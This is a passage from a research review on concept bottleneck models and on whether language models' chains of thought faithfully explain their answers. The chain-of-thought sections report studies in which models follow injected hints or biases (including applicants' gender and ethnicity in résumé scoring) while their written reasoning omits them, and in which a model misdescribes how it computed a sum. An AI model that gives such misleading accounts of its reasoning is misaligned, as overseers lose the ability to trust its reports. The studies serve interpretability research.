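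Later authors turned leakage into a quantity. Moreau and colleagues use this formula for one concept:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted score, c the annotated concept and y the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. The formula gives the share of that uncertainty that the score removes but the concept does not. In a joint model that classified news articles with their photographs, leakage was greater for concepts that the model detected poorly. Moreau and colleagues added a version of the formula to the training loss, so that training penalises leakage directly.

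The formula compares amounts of information and does not depend on where in the image the score comes from. A detector that responds to a proxy instead of the concept can therefore have zero leakage if the proxy always accompanies the concept.

### What the bird labels measure

In October 2026 Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of CUB, the collection of bird photographs used in most work on CBMs. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowd worker recorded which of 312 attributes were present. Koh and colleagues cut the list to 112 attributes and replaced the workers' answers with a majority vote within each species. Most later work uses these class-level labels, which give every photograph of a species the same attributes. A photograph of only a bird's head can therefore be labelled as showing grey legs.

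Saralajew and colleagues found that the class-level labels agreed with the workers' original answers for each photograph on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% where the workers were most certain. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen an attribute that the species label marks as absent. This can happen when the females of a species look different from the males and appear in fewer photographs.

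A detector that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore be about 82% accurate by the class-level labels, yet the standard models reach about 95%. To do so, they must predict attributes that many of the photographs do not show. A model could score 100% by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, without examining any of them in the photograph. Part of the disagreement is noise, because the workers made mistakes, and a detector more accurate than the workers might agree with the class-level labels somewhat more often. But near-perfect concept accuracy on this benchmark partly measures species recognition.

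As part of the audit, Saralajew and colleagues also estimated how accurately a classifier can identify species from the attributes alone. They trained three kinds of classifier on the workers' answers for each photograph, and the best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing and often more than 70% for published CBMs. The attributes could support higher accuracy than 37.5%, because the workers' answers are noisy and a detector's soft score might register real differences in beak shape that the labels "curved" and "not curved" miss. Still, the gap is wide enough to question where the rest of the CBMs' accuracy comes from.

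### Concept embedding models and the bypass gap

A label prediction can draw on information that never appears in the concept scores. A concept embedding model (CEM), for example, represents each concept with a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single score. For each concept, the network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", blends them in proportion to the concept score, and passes the result to the label head. The blended vectors can carry information that the named concepts lack, which usually improves accuracy, but a user sees only the scores.

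Saralajew and colleagues measured how much the scores leave out with what they call the bypass gap:

bypass gap = accuracy of the model's own label head − accuracy of a linear classifier trained on its concept scores

| Model | Concept labels in training | Own label head | Classifier on scores | Bypass gap (points) | Classifier on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Class-level | 76.91% | 69.68% | 7.23 | 74.98% |
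| CEM | Per-image | 67.52% | 52.21% | 15.31 | 68.56% |
| Joint CBM | Class-level | 72.64% | 69.03% | 3.61 | – |
| Joint CBM | Per-image | 58.20% | 57.16% | 1.04 | – |

A gap could also arise because a linear classifier is too weak to extract what the scores contain. This is unlikely for the CEM, because the same kind of classifier recovered nearly all of the model's accuracy when given the vectors (last column). The missing information was therefore in the vectors and not in the scores. Joint CBMs pass only the scores to the label head, so a bypass can hardly explain their smaller gap. A more likely cause, mentioned by Saralajew and colleagues, is that the model's own head was trained together with the detector, while their classifier was trained afterwards.

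They also rounded the scores to zeros and ones. This lowered the species accuracy of the CEM's scores by 13.45 points with per-image labels but by only 0.14 points with class-level labels. Class-level labels give each species its own pattern of 112 zeros and ones, so a detector that has learned to reproduce these patterns reveals the species even when its scores are rounded.

### Where the evidence for a score comes from

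A linear classifier reached 69% from the scores alone, far above 37.5%, and the bypass gap does not explain this. To find out how so much information about species gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models whose detectors differed mainly in how much of the image each could use. The largest, ResNet50, uses most or all of the image. The others were BagNets, in which each feature depends on one small square of the image. The detector scores every square and keeps the highest score. All the detectors in this comparison were trained on class-level concept labels, not on species, and a linear classifier then predicted the species from their scores.

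| What each feature can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| A square 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| A square 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| A square 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel square might contain a head or part of a wing. Restricting the detector to such squares removed most of the excess over 37.5%. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the network may alter more than the visible area, and that the smallest squares cut off shapes and patterns a detector needs. Even so, much of the species information in ordinary concept scores seems to come from the wider photograph. Training the 33-pixel model jointly with the species labels added species information to the scores but made them less accurate for the concepts. Species accuracy from the scores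 rose from 43% to 55%, and concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

A detector confined to small squares can still use the wrong square. Each score in the 33-pixel model comes from one identifiable square, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether that square lay near the body part the concept is named after. They counted a hit when the centre of the square was within about 34 pixels of the marked part.

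| Part named by the concept | Hits, class-level labels | Hits, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. These labels give every photograph of a species the same attributes, so the model can predict the tail's colour by recognising the species. The head is often the easiest part to recognise a species by, so it predicts the tail's colour as well as the tail does, and sometimes better because the tail may be out of view. Per-image labels reduced this reliance on the head but did not eliminate it. Tails and legs remained hard to locate with either kind of label, perhaps because they are small and lie at the edge of the bird.

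Margeloiu and colleagues had seen hints of this in 2021. They used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score, and found that the "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird and that the "leg color" score did not depend particularly on the leg. This was true even of independently trained models. They acknowledged that saliency maps are unreliable, whereas the design of a BagNet fixes which pixels can affect a feature.

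CEMs do not have such local features, so Saralajew and colleagues tested one by blurring the body part that a concept names. The concept score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034 on average. Blurring a random area had nearly the same effect, with a difference of 0.017. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone watching the scores would have seen little sign of these changes.

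These results show that the scores hardly responded to the parts they are named after. It is less clear how the predictions changed. The vectors are the obvious candidate, but small shifts in many scores at once could also change a close decision. Blurred birds are also unusual images, and there is no reported flip rate for random blurs to compare against.

The 33-pixel model's scores did respond to local evidence, but that evidence was often the head. Blurring the named part had a large average effect, 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a random blur had much less. The drop was 0.755 for concepts about the head and 0.135 for all others.

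### Swapping detectors and label heads

A June 2026 experiment by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez seems at first to suggest otherwise. They reasoned that if a detector and its label head have developed a private code, it should stop working with a different head. They trained several CBMs separately on the same concepts, paired one model's detector with another's head, and measured how much accuracy fell.

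Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five joint models on CUB that differed only in their random starting points, then tried all 20 mismatched pairs of detector and head. Species accuracy was 70.7% for the original pairs and 70.2% for the mismatched ones. The detectors agreed with the concept labels 95.7% of the time. They also gave each head the correct concept values but shuffled which value belonged to which concept. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 0.5%, so the heads depended on which concepts were present, not just how many.

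They had given the concept loss the same weight as the label loss. To see what happens when it counts for less, they used artificial pictures of a single shape that varied in form, colour, size and position. Ten concepts described the pictures, and the task had five classes. These are the results for jointly trained models, where λ is the weight of the concept loss:

| λ | Original pairs | Mismatched pairs | Agreement with true concepts |
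|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

In the last row, each model still solved the task almost perfectly, but its concept scores matched the true concepts about as often as coin tosses would. When a detector was paired with a head from a different model, the pair did no better than guessing among five classes, because each detector had learned its own code that only the head trained with it could use. Each model's label still depended on its scores, so interface faithfulness held even though tracking had almost entirely failed.

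Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained one detector with five heads at once, hiding a random fifth of the scores from each head so that the detector would gain little from a code that suited only one head. At λ = 0.1, this raised the accuracy of mismatched pairs from 26.1% to 48.6%. At λ = 0.01, the gain was small.

The CUB result is compatible with the audit, because a swap exposes private codes but not shared proxies. All five detectors had the same design, started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels. The labels were almost certainly class-level, since a label head given the correct concept values identified the species 99.5% of the time, which per-image annotations could not support. If a bird's head is the best guide to its labelled tail colour, all five detectors will probably learn to use it, and each label head will then receive much the same scores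 from any of them. Five hawk detectors that had all learned to respond to the sky would be interchangeable for the same reason.

This reconciliation is an inference, and blurring body parts in the swapped models would test it. It is consistent with a limit of Jethani and colleagues' separate evaluator, which detected private codes but missed associations that any model could learn.

The five detectors sometimes disagreed. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, their scores for "grey legs" were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird. Such disagreement is a useful warning sign, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the detectors are responding to the legs.

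### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

The models so far learned their concepts from annotations of the images they were to classify. Because such annotations are expensive, many developers use post-hoc CBMs instead. They freeze a trained image network and train a small projection that turns its internal activations into concept scores. They then train a label head to predict classes from the scores. The concept labels come either from another image set that is already annotated or from a vision-language model, which can judge whether a phrase fits a picture.

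*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) compared such projections with random ones, whose scores have no meaning. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy with random scores rose towards the original network's as the number of scores grew. Post-hoc CBMs with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than models using the same number of random scores.

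Random scores work because a label head can use them to reconstruct the original activations. Suppose that the activations a, although they consist of many numbers, vary in only m independent directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. A random matrix P and a reversible function σ turn them into K scores, c = σ(Pa). If K is at least m, the head can undo the process:

a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c)

The symbol ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which here reverses the multiplication by PU. Once the head has recovered a, it can apply the original network's final layer and make the same predictions. Real activations don't lie exactly in such a flat space, but they often vary mostly in relatively few directions. When the head can recover the activations this way, high accuracy is not evidence that the scores track the concepts they are named after.

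Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore replaced the learned head with an ideal one, which applies the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes and so can't adapt to a detector's peculiarities. They used artificial images of single objects in 36 classes, each defined by shape, colour and texture.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned head | Ideal head |
|---|---|---|---|
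| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, a quarter of them flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, images of a very different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP (vision-language model) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (vision model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (object detector guided by text) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of these failures was visible with the learned heads. With Grounding DINO's labels, the ideal head performed close to chance, although concept accuracy was 85%. This is probably because a detector can be right most of the time by marking concepts as absent, and Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that Grounding DINO often missed these concepts when they were present. The test was hard for such models because they had trained on natural photographs and here had to label geometric shapes on a white background. Their labels are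 probably better on ordinary photographs.

The second row of the table shows that wrong labels are not always harmful. Random mistakes tend to cancel out because nothing in the image predicts them. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, so if a vision-language model reports a boat whenever it finds water, the projection learns to give water a high "boat" score. Mathematically, training on the wrong labels still gives the right projection if the labelling errors are uncorrelated with the network's activations.

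Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using this correlation to rank imperfect sources of labels. But Grounding DINO would rank first, with the lowest average correlation of the three models, even though it had by far the worst result with an ideal head. The size of the errors evidently matters as well. Their measure for borrowed image sets did better. They trained a classifier to tell the borrowed images from the task's own, and the more easily it succeeded, the worse the concept scores transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. This check needs no concept labels for the task.

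### The defence of leakage

Most of this literature treats leakage as a defect to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that models often need it because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Annotation is costly, nobody can foresee every concept a future task will require, and models with automatically generated lists still tend to be less accurate than black-box networks. Without leakage, a model with an incomplete list may be too inaccurate to use.

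Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part that changes when someone intervenes on the concept and a remainder that stays put. With C for the true concepts, R for all the remainders, X for the image and Y for the label, the first condition is:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

That is, the remainders hold all the information in the image that is relevant to the label but missing from the concepts. The second condition, localisation, requires the changeable part of each representation to contain what its concept contributes to the label, so that intervening on one concept changes only the information about that concept.

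To encourage the first condition, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training loss the label loss computed with every concept set to its annotated value. With the concepts already correct, the model can reduce this loss only by storing useful information in the remainders. The smallest achievable loss is H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C), and training can change only the second term. The proof assumes that localisation already holds. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to hold because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and keeping a concept in one place is simpler than encoding it twice. This is a hypothesis, though an experiment supports it. An ordinary network trained with a similar term and no concept loss developed neurons that predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

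The main experiment used CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. A hybrid model had scores for these 22 and 500 further activations without names, all of which its linear label head could use. Espinosa Zarlenga compared it with an independently trained CBM that had only the 22 scores:

| | Hybrid model | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

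The two models also gave the concepts similar weights. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's label head, and an average of 4.3 matched. Two CBMs with different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the extra loss term, the hybrid model shared only 2.0. By the measures researchers normally use, the leaky model was about as interpretable as the clean one and much more accurate. It also still responded properly when the experimenter corrected its concepts, which some leaky models fail to do when the concept list is incomplete.

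Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from this that calling leaky models uninterpretable means nothing until critics say which measurable property leakage destroys. Incomplete concepts give only a partial explanation with or without leakage, and experts also explain their own judgements only partially. A leak-free model explains no more than a leaky one and is less accurate. Shortcuts, such as recognising a wolf by the snow around it, affect neural networks of every kind, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks it is a mistake to treat them as a leakage problem.

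The argument succeeds against the view that leakage is always harmful, which Saralajew and colleagues also reject. They want developers to identify each source of extra accuracy before crediting the concepts, not necessarily to remove it. It also matters where the leaked information is. In the hybrid model it has its own unnamed activations, whose contribution can be measured from the linear head, so an explanation can report that contribution even if nobody can say what it means. In a CEM the extra information is in the vectors named after the concepts.

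The claim that a leak-free model explains no more is less convincing. The unnamed activations add about 26 points of accuracy, so they must determine the predicted species for many photographs. For those photographs, an explanation that lists only the concepts leaves out what determined the prediction. This is true even if the largest weights all belong to concepts, because 500 small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. A leak-free model might well get those photographs wrong, but its explanation would include everything the label head received.

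The measures used in the defence don't test tracking either. Concept AUC compares the scores with class-level labels, which a detector can predict from the bird's head, and the weight comparison covers only the label head. The choice of labels also affects whether the concepts count as complete. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the full set of 112 concepts as complete because each species has its own pattern of class-level labels. The same set is far from complete under the per-image annotations, which support only 37.5% accuracy.

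### Locality and prototypes

Some developers try to make scores depend on the right part of the image by changing the design of the detector. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that produces a map for each concept, showing where in the image it finds evidence, and uses these maps in computing the scores. One term in the training loss encourages compact maps. On RIVAL-10, a set of photographs in which annotators had outlined each attribute, the model reached 90.2% concept accuracy and 99.1% class accuracy, compared with 85.7% and 98.7% for the best earlier model tested. Locality did not reduce accuracy here, although too strong a preference for compact maps made performance much worse.

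The maps still did not match the outlines closely. On the usual measure of overlap, the shared area divided by the combined area, they scored 16.2%, slightly below the earlier model's 17.1%. On a measure that counts only how much of the highlighted area falls inside the outline, they scored 44.6%, against the earlier model's 39.3%. Both measures factor in classification accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues also point out that, in methods of this kind, a feature deep in a network need not depend on the part of the image at the corresponding position. BagNets avoid this problem by design, but in the audit the 33-pixel version lost about five points of concept accuracy and still used the head to predict the tail.

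*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to make the meaning of a score visible. The model learns a set of prototypes, each with a picture and a list of concepts. For each part of a new image, it selects the most similar prototype and uses that prototype's concepts. A user can compare the pictures with the concept names in advance, and would easily notice if the prototype for "curved beak" were a patch of sky. This comparison doesn't require understanding the network that selects the prototypes, but it also doesn't show which features of an image led to the selection.

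The method needs images to be divided into parts, which the paper describes as extra effort worth making to get correct concepts. Saralajew and colleagues note that on CUB the model had no such division and treated the whole photograph as a single part. Each prototype is then a picture of an entire bird with a list of attributes, so the model can still use the bird's head as a proxy for its tail.

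## What does a causally used chain of thought explain?

The score for "curved beak" is a number whose meaning depends on the name someone gave it. A chain of thought consists of ordinary sentences, so it is easier to read and to trust. But the model's answer may not depend on those sentences at all, and if it does, it may depend on something other than their meaning.

### Direct and indirect effects

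In an invented example, a model is asked whether soup stays warm longer in a steel cup (A) or a foam cup (B). The neutral prompt contains only the question. The biased prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is A. After the neutral prompt, the model writes a trace about how well foam insulates. After the biased prompt, it writes that thick steel holds a lot of heat, and it never mentions the professor.

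An experimenter can paste either trace after either prompt, make the model answer, and read off the probability it gives to A:

| | Neutral trace | Biased trace |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Biased prompt | 0.30 | 0.90 |

With p(x, z) for the probability of A given prompt x and trace z, and with 0 for neutral and 1 for biased, the effects are:

total effect = p(x₁, z₁) − p(x₀, z₀) = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

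direct effect = p(x₁, z₀) − p(x₀, z₀) = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

indirect effect = p(x₁, z₁) − p(x₁, z₀) = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

The direct effect is the effect of the professor's opinion when the trace stays the same, so it measures the influence that bypasses the trace. The indirect effect is the effect of changing the trace when the prompt stays the same, and it accounts for six sevenths of the total effect.

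The size of the indirect effect depends on which prompt stays in place. With the neutral prompt, swapping in the biased trace raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.50, an effect of 0.30 instead of 0.60. The argument for steel has more influence here when the professor's opinion is also in the prompt. Some researchers measure both effects from the neutral starting point, which here would give a direct effect of 0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.30. These add up to 0.40, and the other 0.30 of the total effect comes from the prompt and the trace acting together.

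The experimenter knows that the trace strongly affects the answer, but not why the model wrote an argument for steel. She takes both traces as given, just as someone who sets a beak score by hand takes the score as given. Someone who reads only the biased trace will think the model chose A because of how steel holds heat, although the difference between the two runs began with the professor.

The numbers also don't show which property of the trace changed the answer. It could be the argument about heat, a last sentence that recommends steel, or how often the word "steel" appears. To find out, the experimenter would have to change one property at a time. If the probability of A stayed near 0.90 with only the last sentence left in the trace, the argument would not have been necessary for the answer.

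### Hints that the trace leaves out

Much of the evidence on what traces omit comes from hint tests, which resemble the professor example. Experimenters add a hint to the prompt, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) used such tests to argue that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They objected to the common practice of treating chains of thought as a way to interpret the model. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did this, including 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

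Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. On later questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the traces justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In a later test, traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned an injected answer about 25% of the time, and traces from DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The rate depends on the test. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the same reasoning training.

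Barez and colleagues also describe traces that contain a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. A model might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer. In other cases, the model can reach the same answer without a step it has written. After experimenters deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues attribute this to parallel computation in language models. Many parts of the network can reach the same answer by different routes, while a trace can describe only one route at a time.

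Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful if its steps are sound, the conclusion causally depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. Soundness is an odd condition for faithfulness, because a model that reasoned badly and described its bad reasoning accurately would fail it. The completeness condition is milder than it sounds, because Barez and colleagues accept that a trace need not match the internal computation one to one. They call a trace "causal" if its steps affect the answer, and they say that such a trace may still leave out relevant parts of the process. By these definitions, the biased trace about the steel cup is causal but unfaithful.

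In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) replied that hint tests confuse an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. They argue that turning a parallel computation into a short text leaves things out, so a missing hint does not prove that the rest of the trace is false. They first ran the usual hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of multi-step reasoning questions. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the traces omitted the hint.

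They then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. With the professor hint, about 20% to 40% of the traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed, and for the other two models the figure was mostly below 20%. This helps their case less than they suggest, because in most of these cases the model gave the same answer without the trace, though it might still have used the trace when it was there.

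The other test trains a model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checks whether its answer changes. It applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, and a trace passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer. At least half of the eligible traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed. A pass is evidence that the answer relies on something the forgotten step describes, but not that writing the step made any difference.

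### More attempts and the indirect effect of a hint

If traces omit hints for lack of room, more attempts should bring the hint out. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces for each question, kept the n traces that led to the hinted answer, and counted the c traces among these that mentioned the hint. The chance of finding at least one mention in k traces drawn from the n is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

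C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for gemma-3-4b but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With the metadata and black-squares hints, it barely rose for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava take the rising curves as a sign of incompleteness and the flat ones as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

The curves can't cleanly separate the two. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its traces would also reach 0.89 at sixteen attempts, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A model that mentioned it in 0.1% of its traces would stay below 0.02, which looks flat. The metric shows that some models can mention some hints, but someone who reads only one trace may well not learn about the hint.

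The counts also have a problem. A language model judged whether each trace mentioned the hint, and annotations made by hand confirmed only 36% of the mentions it reported. It also found only 31% of the mentions in those annotations. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test and the forgetting test on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held. That check does not cover the curves for repeated attempts.

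The best part of their reply is a mediation analysis, which uses the same kind of swap as the soup example. They measured both effects from the neutral prompt:

direct effect = average of p(x₁, z₀) − p(x₀, z₀)

indirect effect = average of p(x₀, z₁) − p(x₀, z₀)

The traces in this analysis did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect on the probability of the hinted answer was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on every question set. The direct effect was larger for gemma-3-4b on two of the three question sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The direct effect generally dominated when the metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect generally dominated when black squares marked it. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that when the answer is plainly revealed, the trace does little except justify it.

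They also tested two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, and again found indirect effects in several settings. With the metadata hint, however, Qwen-3-32B's traces lowered the probability of the hinted answer, while the direct route raised it.

The results show that a trace can do more than justify an answer the model would have given anyway. But a trace that passes on the hint's influence without mentioning the hint misleads readers about where the answer came from. A larger indirect effect means that more of the hint's influence passes through text that omits it. The mediation analysis therefore supports the claim that the answer depends on the trace, but it doesn't resolve the objection that the trace leaves out a cause of the answer.

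Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests give one factor priority over all the others that may have influenced an answer, which turns a test of faithfulness into a test of plausibility. The objection is weaker because experimenters in these tests pick the factor because adding it changed the answer, not because readers expect to see it. A trace can't list every influence, but leaving out one that changed the answer is a serious omission.

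Hints are artificial, but the same kind of omission can occur without them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of a model that assesses résumés. An applicant's gender and ethnicity affect its judgement, but the trace does not mention them. Like the dominant selector in the film-review example, the model gives acceptable reasons for a decision that had another cause.

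Zaman and Srivastava looked for signs of the hint inside the network using the logit lens, a method that converts a network's intermediate activity into the words it most resembles. In traces that never mentioned the professor, words related to the hint appeared near "answer", after contrast words such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. Their appearance at the start of numbered steps suggests that the hint influences how the model lays out its argument from early on. These findings are a first clue about why the model writes the biased trace, but they show only where the hint is active, not the computation that turns it into an argument.

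### Patching hidden states

Swapping whole traces changes the text the model reads. Researchers can instead keep the text fixed and change the hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes for each token at each layer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, ran the same question with and without a trace. In the run with the trace, they used a method called patching to overwrite the hidden states at the trace's tokens with states from the run without it. They then measured how far the log-probability of a fixed reference answer fell.

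Any damage to a network may lower this number, so they also patched an equal number of tokens chosen at random from the rest of the prompt. With Δt for the drop from patching the trace and Δc for the drop from patching the other tokens, their index is:

index = max(0, Δt − Δc) / (Δt + Δc)

If patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching other tokens lowers it by 1, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. An index of zero means that the trace mattered no more than the other tokens. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call one minus this index the bypass score. Their main test used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and eight questions:

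| Task | Index for each question |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.080, 0.000, 0.125 |
| Logic | 0.367, 0.564, 0.000 |
| Question answering | 0.000, 0.000 |

These figures average 0.142. The paper's text gives a mean of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, which do not match its table. The abstract's maximum of about 0.56 does match. A later version, *Bypassing the Rationale*, extends the audit to several model families, including Phi, Qwen and DialoGPT. It also renames the index from "CoT-mediated influence" to "CoT Mediation Index". Both names are abbreviated as CMI, so a figure labelled CMI could come from either version.

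Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often bypass the trace when producing their answers. A low index is weaker evidence of this than the name "bypass score" suggests. If patching the trace and patching the other tokens both lower the log-probability by 4, the index is zero, even though the trace had a large effect. In two of the questions with an index of zero, patching the other tokens caused large drops, which they interpret as general fragility.

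Averaging over layers can also hide an influence. The first arithmetic question has a mean index of only 0.080 in the table, but its index reached the maximum of 1.0 for some spans of layers. The answer seems to have depended on the trace within a narrow part of the network. For the two question-answering items, the index was zero in every span.

The paper also tested whether a more revealing trace has more influence. The researchers told models that someone would monitor their reasoning and asked them to write out any strategic considerations. Signs of manipulation in the text rose by an average of 5.10 points on a 100-point scale, but some questions still showed no dependence on the trace. Eight questions and a model of half a billion parameters are a narrow basis for conclusions about language models in general.

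### Traces from the wrong maze

A trace can also help a model without describing how the model solved the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied this with mazes, because a computer can check every line of a maze trace. The model had to write a path from a start to a goal in a grid of 30 by 30 cells.

The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell, it adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, then explores the cell with the smallest total. A trace records each cell the algorithm adds to the list or finishes with, along with both numbers. A checking program replayed the traces that models wrote and rejected any with an illegal move, such as exploring a wall. It also rejected traces whose search led to a different path from the model's answer.

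Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from the correct trace for each maze. Others learned from swapped traces, where each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with the record of a search through a different maze. One set of models trained on mazes made of corridors without loops, and another on cave-like mazes with randomly placed walls. The last column of the table shows results on a type of cave that neither set saw in training.

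| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Valid traces among these | Correct paths, new caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Corridors | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Caves | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Caves | Swapped | 89.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% |

Training on traces from the wrong maze worked at least as well as training on traces from the right maze, and far better than training without traces. The models trained on the wrong traces never wrote a valid trace before a correct path, so reading one of their traces as a record of the search would always be a mistake.

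The models trained on correct traces also produced less reliable traces on harder problems. In a separate experiment with 50,000 mazes, 87.9% of correct paths followed a valid trace when the mazes were as hard as those in training, but only 51.8% did on the hardest mazes. One illegal step makes a whole trace invalid, so an invalid trace from these models may still describe most of a sensible search, though the same isn't true of the swapped traces.

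Further training did not restore the traces' validity. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. The cave model trained on correct traces went from 56.2% to 89.1% correct paths, but the share of those correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corridor model, accuracy and validity both rose at least slightly, so the reward doesn't always make traces less valid. But it doesn't favor valid traces when the model can find the path another way.

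It isn't clear how the swapped traces helped. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the training data but did not edit the traces of a finished model, so they did not measure direct and indirect effects. The extra tokens may give the network more steps to compute the path, and the hidden states at those tokens may hold useful results that the words do not express. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and others in which models given meaningless filler, such as dots, solved some problems they otherwise could not. Or the swapped traces may mainly improve what the network learns in training, and the finished model may make little use of them.

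Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. When they swapped a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the share approached 100%. A model that learns from a mixture can't rely on either pattern. They also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text, and got broadly similar results. Still, mazes are a special case, because a model that has learned English from billions of sentences is more likely to connect the words of a trace with their usual meaning than a model that has only seen coordinates.

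Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, shows the same gap between description and computation when it adds 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues report a study of this sum by Lindsey and others, who used attribution graphs to follow the steps inside the network that contribute to an output. They found that the model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, including a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

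The model wrote its description after the answer, so the answer could not have depended on it. Barez and colleagues present this as an unfaithful chain of thought, but the case is about whether a model can report its own workings, not about a trace that it uses. Even if the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering and then relied on it, an experimenter could confirm that editing the 15 changed the sum and still not know how the network had produced the 15.

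### Explanations that help predict behaviour

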